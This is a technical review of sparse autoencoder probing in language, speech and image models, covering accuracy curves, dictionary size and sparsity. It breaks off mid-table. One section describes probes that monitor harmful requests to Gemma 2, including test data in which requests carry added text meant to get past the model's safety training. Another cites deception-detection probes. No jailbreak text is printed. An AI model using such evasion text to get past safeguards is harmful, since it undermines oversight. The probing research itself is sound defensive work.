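Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, report average AUC on the 113 tasks with one latent and with five. They use layer 9 of two small models, dictionaries of 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. Their own method, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead computes the latents' activations by a separate optimisation for each input. It is meant to learn the same dictionary every time it is trained.

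| Method | Pythia-160M, k = 1 | Pythia-160M, k = 5 | GPT-2 Small, k = 1 | GPT-2 Small, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The first latent raises average AUC from 0.5 to between 0.67 and 0.75. The next four together add only 0.05 to 0.08. Individual tasks may follow very different curves from the average. The average would also rise by 0.05 if a fifth of the tasks jumped by 0.25 and the rest stayed flat.

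The average scores are stable across three training runs, with every standard deviation in the table rounding to 0.00. But SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can learn quite different latents, which is the problem Choi and colleagues set out to solve. The stable averages are therefore no evidence that the probe finds the same latents each time.

ConSDL also tends to divide concepts more finely. In Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found one latent for baseball in the ReLU SAE, but separate latents for team names, pitching and positions on the field in ConSDL. ConSDL still does better on average with a single latent, scoring 0.73 against 0.70 at k = 1, and the two are level at 0.78 by k = 5. Finer splitting might be expected to have the opposite effect, with ConSDL starting behind and catching up as k grows. Perhaps few of the 113 tasks concern concepts that ConSDL splits,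 or perhaps its latents are more precise in other ways, but the averages are not enough to tell which.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tested more values of k, doubling from 1 to 32, on layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured accuracy, so their scores are not comparable with the AUCs above. Their SAE design applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, then uses the same set of directions to detect features and to rebuild the input. It clearly beat the available SAEs on Karvonen and colleagues' probing tasks, but its gains on the 113 tasks were marginal. On these tasks, an existing design, a Matryoshka SAE, did better at layer 20 when both had an L0 of 40.

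Kantamneni and colleagues found similarly small differences in 2025 when they compared eight SAE designs with k = 16. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. L0, the number of active latents per token, has had a more consistent effect. Noroozi and colleagues compared versions of their SAE with L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320, and the version with 320 did best on the 113 tasks at both layers and both widths they tried.

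## Harmful requests and styles of speech: is a concept in one latent or in many?

A concept seems to be concentrated in one latent if a probe works with that latent alone, and spread out if the probe needs twenty. Two studies used the accuracy curve to judge this, one for harmful requests to a chatbot and the other for styles of speech. The study of harmful requests also tested its probes on examples of a different kind from those in training, and sparse probes that had looked nearly perfect did distinctly worse.

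### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a collection of research notes. They wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not, and tested this by detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counts as harmful if the user wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses.

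The dataset has 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 test examples from other sources. Some harmful requests come with added text meant to get past the model's safety training. Some harmless requests contain alarming text but ask only for an innocuous operation on it. The added text and operations in the test set never occur in training, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising ones it has already seen.

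Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do well on this set. A dense probe can use its thousands of weights to fit accidental differences between the classes, whereas a probe with a few latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter most.

The probes used latents from layer 20, usually taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the request. The activation at the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request there.

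The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data.

According to the post's summary, about 20 latents are needed to fit the training data. In its results section, which covers values of k from 2 to 50, sparse probes close most of the gap to the dense probe by k = 5, though a small gap usually remains. Both can be true if performance keeps improving slowly after k = 5. For example, if the latents were independent and each had an AUC of 0.82, five together would reach 0.98 and 20 would exceed 0.999. A union of latents would give a similar curve if five covered 96% of the harmful requests and another 15 covered the rest.

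Selecting latents by mean difference and selecting them with an L1 penalty, adjusted until roughly k latents remained, gave similar results. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of the ranking produced the curve. But both methods select latents for how well they work on the training data, without testing whether they would work elsewhere.

### The curve on unfamiliar requests

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the sparse probes were clearly less accurate than the dense probe on unfamiliar data. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because probes that had learned chance patterns in the training examples would also have failed on new examples of the same kind, and these did not. Smith and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to spurious correlations that hold throughout the familiar data but not beyond it. An accuracy curve measured on familiar data cannot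 reveal these correlations, because they are as useful there as the real signal.

Smith and colleagues found one such correlation through the latents. In an early version of the experiment, a latent that fired on question marks was among the best because only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiments, which presumably helped the dense probe as well.

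Dense probes for harmful requests do not always generalize this well. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested them on seven chat models and found accuracy above 98% on familiar data. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, every probe caught fewer than half, and some caught almost none. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of familiar requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of them. These accuracies are not comparable with an AUC of 0.999, since a probe can miss nearly every harmful request at a fixed threshold and still rank them all above harmless ones. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a dense probe detects harm itself.

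### What the autoencoder contributes

How concentrated harmful intent appears to be in a single latent also depends on the SAE's training data. Google DeepMind had trained its SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith and colleagues continued the training on real chats. This clearly improved the best single latent, which in some cases came close to the dense probe on unfamiliar data. Overall, the extra training closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes.

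Training new SAEs on chats alone worked about as well. Adding the probe's own examples to the training data made no significant difference, nor did resetting some latents so they could learn new features. The language model was the same throughout, so the best single latent improved because the dictionary changed, not because the model represented harmful intent differently.

Smith and colleagues also measured what the SAE loses by comparing dense probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations with probes trained on the activations themselves. The table shows the drop in performance.

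| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the drop is about 27 times as large on unfamiliar data as on familiar test data. A linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on all the latents at once, because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the decoder's directions. So some of the shortfall remains even with no limit on k, though it is barely visible on familiar data.

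### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues list four possible reasons why sparse probes did worse on unfamiliar requests, and they suspect a mixture.

The model may have no compact concept of harmful intent. A probe would then need many latents even with a perfect SAE, because the labels would not correspond to any simple combination of the model's concepts. The labels might also reflect a vague idea that depends on the values of whoever set the rules, although it would then be surprising that a dense probe generalizes so well.

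One reader of the post suggested a variant of this explanation, in which the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the one used to label the data. A sparse probe would then need the latent for the model's concept plus others to correct for the difference, while a dense probe could fit the labels directly. To test SAEs fairly, the reader proposed predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

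*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports results that seem to favour a compact concept. In 12 small models, a single direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had a mean AUC of 0.982. When Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction from the activations of four chat models, new probes fitted to what was left had a mean AUC of only 0.598. But removing that direction makes the averages of the two classes equal in every direction, so a linear probe would have little difference to detect even if hundreds of separate features had made up the original one. The direction also depends on the extraction method. Taking the maximum over all tokens and taking the last token gave directions about 73 degrees apart.

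Alternatively, harmful intent may be simple in the model, but the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or its dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, forcing the probe to approximate them with others. Both explanations fit the losses in reconstruction and the results of an experiment on artificial data with known features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The directions in the SAEs' dictionaries were substantially wrong, and replacing the encoder with a slower method that solves for each input's activations separately did not help. With the true dictionary, the same method supported accuracy of about 0.97 on combinations of features absent from training. A poor dictionary alone can therefore cause failure on unfamiliar data. However, dense probes also struggled on those new combinations, unlike the dense probe for harmful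 requests in Gemma.

The fourth explanation is that the dictionary represents spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents does not favor the real ones. This would be the easiest problem to fix, since a person could remove the spurious latents. But Smith and colleagues think they had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and Kantamneni and colleagues gained only a little from pruning latents on their own tasks.

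### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

After the post came out, Neel Nanda, one of its authors, argued on X that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better on this test. The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks disagreed. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into understandable latents, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to generalize much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, but that its failure would reflect on interpretability in general rather than on SAEs in particular.

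Nanda replied that the team had also changed its view because of other failed applications and known faults such as absorption. He would have been content with SAE probes that came close to dense ones, but wrote that "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Marks clarified that he objected to experiments that merely force a probe to use few latents. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the probe may use.

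Marks's objection is a good reason not to judge an SAE by how accurate its sparse probes are on unfamiliar data. It does not apply to the reconstruction test, which involves no sparse probe. A perfect SAE would rebuild the activations exactly, so a dense probe would lose nothing. The loss of 0.048 therefore counts against the SAE whether or not Marks is right, but it is uncertain how much of the sparse probes' shortfall this loss explains.

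The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) responds to such findings by arguing that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to look for than to detecting known ones. Nanda had also said that most of the interesting uses of SAEs come from discovery.

### Laughter, emotion and accent in a speech model

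*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, which uses a small language model to turn text into speech. The model processes text tokens followed by speech tokens, and each speech token represents 40 milliseconds of sound. The SAEs have 16,384 latents, with about 50 active on each token.

Separate probes for laughter, four emotions and eleven accents were each trained against the same 500 neutral clips, using the activation at the last token of the speech sample. A logistic regression was fitted to all the latents, which were then ranked by the size of their average weights. The probe was refitted to the top 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 latents to see how concentrated each concept is.

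They published scores for k = 1 but not for k = 5 to 100. For laughter, they also give the score with all 16,384 latents. All values in the table are AUCs, averaged over the four emotions and the eleven accents.

| Layer | Laughter, one latent | Laughter, all latents | Laughter, raw activations | Emotion, one latent | Emotion, raw activations | Accent, one latent | Accent, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
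| 0 | 0.508 | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.507 | 0.966 | 0.510 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.762 | 0.986 |
| 8 | 0.909 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 1.000 | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| 23 | 0.831 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 1.000 |

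The three concepts are almost equally concentrated at their best layers, where one latent scores between 0.925 and 0.929. Accent peaks at layer 8, while laughter and emotion peak at layer 16. The choice of layer matters far more than the choice of concept. Between layers 16 and 20, the score of a single laughter latent falls from 0.929 to 0.695, although a probe on all the latents stays at 1.000. Closing most of the 0.305 gap at layer 20 might take one or two more latents, or it might take a hundred.

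The dictionary may split laughter between latents at layer 20. Koriagin and colleagues list one latent there for the sound of human laughter and another for laughter-like vocal events. The ranking could also have lowered the score, because a joint fit can divide the weight among similar latents. Testing every latent separately might have found one that scored higher.

At layer 0, the best-ranked latents are hardly better than guessing, but all the latents together reach 0.866 for laughter. This layer is the output of the embedding step, before the model combines information from different tokens, so a latent can respond only to the current token. A latent that fired on 1.6% of the laughter clips and on no neutral ones would have an AUC of only 0.508, so the low score is consistent with laughter being split across many latents that each detect a small share of the clips.

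The dense scores are suspiciously high. The laughter, emotional, accented and neutral clips come from four different collections of recordings, so a probe could separate one collection's clips from the neutral ones by detecting its microphone or background noise, without detecting emotion or accent. The researchers also point out that the Welsh and New Zealand accents have only one speaker each, so those probes may partly respond to the speaker's voice. Comparing happy speech with sad speech, or Scottish speakers with Irish ones, would keep each comparison within one collection.

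The ranking also has a small data leak, because it relies on weights averaged over fits that together used every clip, including the test clips. Testing on clips from a new collection would help to separate the style of speech from the recording, but none of the probing tests does this.

Koriagin and colleagues' steering experiment provides better evidence that at least one latent is related to laughter. When they increased the activation of the latent for laughter-like events during generation, the estimated probability of laughter in the output rose from 0.015 to 0.791.

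### What an early plateau leaves untested

If accuracy on familiar data levels off early, a few latents are enough to separate those examples. This does not show whether the same latents work on other data, or whether latents that added nothing would be useful there.

Suppose a latent for a style of phrasing fires on every harmful request in the familiar data and on no harmless one, while a latent for harm itself fires on 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The phrasing latent ranks first, and AUC is 1 at both k = 1 and k = 2. Now suppose that in unfamiliar data the phrasing latent fires on half of the texts in each class, while the harm latent fires at the same rates as before. AUC is then 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.72 at k = 2, if the probe gives more weight to phrasing. The harm latent provides all of the probe's ability to detect harm in the new data, even though adding it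 did not raise AUC on the familiar data.

Extra latents may not help on unfamiliar data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They built groups of up to five, at each step combining the 50 best groups so far with the 500 best single latents. Larger groups were more accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they did not beat the best single latent and sometimes did worse. This is a demanding comparison, because identifying the best single latent requires labels from the unfamiliar data. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy every time, but it was usually one that the search on the original training data had missed.

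Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same problem without an SAE. They trained deception probes on role-play scenarios, using the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most. Using labels from the new data, they could select 8 to 15 of these directions that generalized well. On the two harder tests, AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 and from 0.606 to 0.832, although the probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. Ranking the directions by their weights in the role-play probe did about as poorly as using the full activations. So a small set of directions that works on new data can exist even when a ranking based on the role-play data fails to find it.

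SAE probes sometimes transfer to new data better than dense ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that detect personal information in messages to a shopping and services company's AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. In the real messages, probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did. The company suggests that possible reasons include a larger difference between training and test data than in earlier studies, a smaller dictionary with less feature splitting, and the use of Japanese as well as English. The probes were not limited to a fixed number of latents, so the result doesn't show whether probes on only a few latents would have kept the advantage.

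## Changing the autoencoder instead of the probe: dictionary size and sparsity

So far k has varied while the SAE stayed the same. One can also fix k and train a new SAE with a larger dictionary or a different L0. The language model stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the SAE or from how the probe's latents were picked.

### One latent from a growing dictionary

Gao and colleagues fixed k at one. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks and scored each SAE by the lowest loss that any single latent achieved on each task:

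$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

Here y is the label and z_i is the value of latent i before the SAE sets all but its largest latents to zero. In GPT-2 small, this loss generally fell as the dictionary grew. The measure is lenient because a latent can score well on a text where the SAE would have set it to zero. Gao and colleagues warn that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

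*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a less consistent result for the same layer of the same model. The researchers measured the accuracy of single-latent probes on eight datasets, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. They describe the effect of size as "complex and dataset dependent". They also plot accuracy for probes with 50 latents, but draw no conclusion from it. Differences in sparsity are unlikely to explain the mixed results, because L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Reconstruction error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so a larger SAE can have a lower reconstruction error without its best latent for a given concept becoming a more accurate probe.

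The two results are compatible. An average over 61 tasks can improve steadily while performance on individual tasks goes up and down, and the loss can fall without any change in accuracy if the probe only becomes more confident in answers that were already right.

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Their 35 probing tasks hardly distinguished between the sizes. A harder test did. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned gender along with profession. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

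$$\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

where the ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.57.

When the researchers removed 20 latents, most SAE designs scored worse as the dictionary grew. The decline persisted in most designs when they removed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, so it doesn't seem to occur just because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting and absorption cause the decline. Undertraining may also contribute, since every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens regardless of size.

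### Why more latents can mean a slower curve

In the earlier example of "blue" and "square" latents that merge into a "blue square" latent, the larger dictionary needs one active latent per object instead of two, so training for sparsity favours the merger. With three colours and three shapes, the small dictionary has six latents and the larger one has nine, one per combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, the AUCs of a probe are:

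| Concept | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 at k = 1 | 0.67, 0.83, 1 |
| Blue square | 0.88, 1 | 1 at k = 1 |

With a larger dictionary, accuracy rises more slowly for "blue" and faster for "blue square" as the probe uses more latents. Benchmark labels tend to be broad, like "blue", so their accuracy is more likely to rise slowly. A probe with five latents would show no difference between the dictionaries in this example, which may be one reason probing scores distinguish dictionary sizes so poorly.

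A larger dictionary can also capture information that a smaller one misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests how often this happens with a method called stitching, which copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE now represents the same thing twice. The outcome depends largely on whether the smaller SAE already has a latent with a similar direction, so the paper separates the two cases with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

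By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE has no similar latent. A probe for that phrase should start at a much higher accuracy on the larger SAE. The other 57% are versions of latents in the smaller SAE, sometimes of several at once. Whether a larger dictionary helps with a given concept therefore depends on which kind of latent it adds, and there is no reason for that to be the same across eight datasets.

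### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to add fine latents without losing the general ones. The designers order the dictionary and choose several cut-off points, for example after the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. Training then minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at every cut-off:

$$\sum_{m}\big\|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\big\|_2^2$$

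where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The first 2,000 latents have to do a reasonable job without help, which pushes them towards broad concepts.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this works. Turning off the general latent on the 5% of inputs with the specific feature lowered the average total activation by 0.05, which reduces the sparsity term of the loss by 0.05λ, where λ is the weight on that term. If the general latent is in the inner part of a Matryoshka dictionary and the specific latent is outside it, turning off the general latent also makes the inner part miss the general feature on those inputs, raising its average squared error by 0.05. When λ is below 1, this increase is larger than the reduction in the sparsity term, so absorption raises the loss. This protection against absorption is lost if both latents end up in the same part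 of the dictionary.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures when L0 was between 40 and 200. These five included single-latent probing, absorption and the test with professors and nurses, and the lead was about 30–40% on the last two. Matryoshka SAEs' scores on the professors and nurses test generally rose with dictionary size. According to the main text, no other design improved in this way, but according to a figure caption, the basic ReLU design did too, from the lowest starting point.

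Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than the best standard designs, and their advantage often disappeared when L0 was above 200. They also lost their lead on the professors-and-nurses test in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Choi and colleagues also found that the Matryoshka SAE did about as well as its competitors on that model.

### Are the finer latents real features?

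Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover the model's true features, which a small dictionary merges because it has too few latents. If so, when a probe for a broad concept gains accuracy slowly as latents from a large SAE are added, the slow rise reflects the model itself, which has many narrow features and no broad one. Alternatively, the large SAE's narrow latents may be composites, learned because they let the SAE keep fewer latents active. The slow rise would then be an artefact of the SAE, and the smaller dictionary would match the model's features more closely. Both explanations predict a slower rise with the larger SAE, so observing one is not enough to tell which is correct.

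*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for composite latents with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Its meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and represents each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents with about four of them. The Albert Einstein latent breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent breaks down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

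GPT-4o-mini could usually identify a latent from the descriptions of its meta-latents, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

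This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse the contents of small ones, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck. If the model distinguishes the two men at that layer, the Einstein direction probably contains something specific to him, which the meta-SAE could have missed because it explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A model might also have a genuine Einstein feature that lies near its features for other scientists. A meta-SAE would then find "scientist" as the part these features share, just as it would if the Einstein feature were a composite.

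The shared first letters are stronger evidence that some latents are composites. A genuine rugby feature has no obvious reason to lie close to other words that start with R, but the closeness makes sense if the SAE folded the letter into the rugby latent, as happened with the latent for "short". Composites don't explain the "make sure" latent, though, or the others that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. A large dictionary probably contains both composites and latents like these, so a slow curve needs checking concept by concept.

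### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

Both accounts assume that a feature is a single direction, but some features seem to need more than one. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can represent the circle with only four latents, two per dimension (one for each sign, because latent activations cannot be negative), or it can cover the circle with many latents that each fire on a short arc.

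The choice matters for a probe. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, with Monday on the first axis, and other words activate none of these latents. Under mean-difference selection, the AUCs are:

| Dictionary | Tuesday, against the other days | Any day, against other words |
|---|---|---|
| Four latents, two per dimension | 0.83, 1 | 0.71 or 0.79 (two latents tie for first place), then 1 |
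| Seven latents, one per day | 1 at k = 1 | 0.57, 0.64, 0.71, … 1 at k = 7 |

As in the example with colours and shapes, tiling helps the probe for the specific concept but hurts the probe for the general one. Unlike in that example, a circle can be divided into any number of arcs. With 24 arcs, the probe for "any day" could need 24 latents.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how many latents an SAE would spend on such features. They treat training as a budgeting problem. The SAE has N latents, gives $n_i$ of them to feature i, and minimises

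$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i=N,\qquad p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\quad L(n)\propto n^{-\beta}$$

where $p_i$ is how often the i-th most common feature occurs and L is the loss that remains on it. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents keep paying off slowly for a long time. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The researchers acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions.

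When α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

because the SAE keeps tiling common features instead of finding rare ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature could absorb extra latents in this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Probes for rare concepts would then gain little from a larger dictionary, while probes for common, broad ones would get slower.

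Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave like this. They estimate α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents in Gemma Scope fire. But those rates fall as rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74, which under the definition above would make α negative, and the model does not allow that. Their experiments with trained SAEs are more useful. On hollow spheres, where the feature always has the same strength, SAEs kept using more latents, in some cases past 10,000. When the strength varied, as it seems to in real models, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension.

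*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, from June 2026, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by proof. Take a feature with d dimensions and strength t, and require the SAE to rebuild every instance of it to within an error ε. If at most a latents may be active for this feature at once, and a is less than d, the number of latents needed is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-a)/a}$$

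where C is a constant that depends on d and a, but not on the error. With one active latent and an allowed error of a tenth of the strength, the bound is proportional to 10 for two dimensions, 100 for three and 10,000 for five. With d active latents, d are enough and the error is zero.

The result therefore depends on how many latents the SAE activates per feature. According to the paper, the L1 penalty pushes this number down to one. A point halfway between two perpendicular latents needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a single latent pointing directly at it needs only 1. Adding that latent lowers the loss, which proves that the solution with fewer latents is not a minimum.

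The argument about training makes two assumptions that limit how far it applies to real dictionaries. First, it fixes the feature's strength, as in the setting where Michaud and colleagues also saw tiling. Second, it gives every input the best possible activations for the dictionary, while a real encoder has to compute them with one weighted sum and one threshold per latent. A threshold that confines a latent to a short arc at one strength will be wrong at another, which may be why tiling stopped when the strength varied.

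The paper's own SAE design activates latents in groups, so one group can represent a whole subspace. In GPT-2, its absorption score was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for the best standard design trained on the same data. The lower score is a useful improvement, but it tests the theory only indirectly, since nobody has shown that first letters are multi-dimensional features.

### Setting L0

Probe accuracy also depends on the number of active latents (L0) when the dictionary size is fixed. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0 and ran k-sparse probes on the 113-task benchmark. In both models, F1 rose with L0, peaked at an L0 of around 200 and then declined.

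The paper explains the results at low L0 with artificial data in which the correct features are known. One dataset has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. If two features tend to occur together, each one's latent also included some of the other, and if they tend not to, it included the other with a negative sign. Training favors these mixtures because an SAE that is allowed too few active latents can reconstruct its input better by combining several likely features in each one. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing exactly the correct features.

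A probe on a mixed latent gives false positives when the latent fires for other features, and adding latents with negative weights can cancel some of these errors. Accuracy then keeps rising past k = 1 even if the model has a single clean direction for the concept, and the later latents reflect the SAE's errors more than the concept.

When L0 was too high, the SAE again mixed features, though many latents were still correct. SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent performed much better in this range than SAEs with one threshold for all latents.

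The best L0 also depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, because the SAE could represent only the 25 most common features. Comparing dictionary sizes at one fixed L0 is therefore not quite neutral, because an L0 that suits the small dictionary may be too low for the large one.

An L0 of 200 is not always best. For first letters, the best single latents came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100. Gao and colleagues also found that single-latent scores rose and then fell as L0 increased, and were worse at 512, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues saw scores only rise, but the SAEs they describe in detail go up to an L0 of about 190. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that many public SAEs, which often have an L0 below 100, are too sparse. Their evidence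 supports this for 16-latent probes on varied tasks.

### Sets of latents in image models

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, choose latents by a rule that avoids duplicates. Their SAEs have between 128 and 4,096 latents and read the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each labelled concept, such as a bird's breast pattern or the presence of an umbrella, the procedure is:

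1. Pick the latent whose firing best matches the label.
2. Set aside the images on which it fires.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the positives that remain.
4. Count an image as positive if any chosen latent fires, and stop when F1 no longer improves or the set has three latents.

In the earlier example with three copies of one latent, this rule would skip the spare copies and find the missing part of the concept at k = 2.

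Sets of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents in all four SAE designs. This suggests that human concepts are often spread over a few latents in image models too. However, the rule accepts an image when any latent in the set fires, so it can only represent unions. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with the example of a "striped belly", which the SAE splits into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. That concept is the intersection of the two latents, so the rule would also accept every image of a striped wing.

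Klotz and colleagues also ran the procedure on untrained SAEs with random weights. The untrained scores rose with dictionary size because there were more latents to choose from. They therefore subtracted the untrained score at each size, using the same matching rule for both. After this correction, larger dictionaries no longer reliably scored higher. On the bird images with CLIP, one SAE design peaked at 256 latents, another at 512 and a third at 2,048, while the fourth was still improving at 4,096. On photographs of everyday scenes, the scores mostly rose and then levelled off.

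A second test used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird's breast changed from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. For one common autoencoder design on the bird images, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to these edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Some of the latents matched to a concept in a larger dictionary seem to track things that merely occur alongside it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Gao and colleagues took the best latent from each dictionary without correcting for the number of latents, so part of the improvement they found with size may come from having more latents to choose from.

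## Testing whether a sudden gain is real: a benchmark audit and data with known features

Every point on an accuracy curve would shift a little if researchers drew new training and test texts, so a sudden gain needs an explanation only if it is larger than that shift. In May 2026, Chanin measured the size of these shifts for the probing tests in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark suite.

### How much the scores vary between runs

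Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a different random seed for each run. Any difference between runs is therefore measurement noise. The suite has two versions of sparse probing. The original averages accuracy over five datasets, and a later one over the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

| k | Five datasets: mean accuracy | Standard deviation | 113 tasks: mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
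|---|---|---|---|---|
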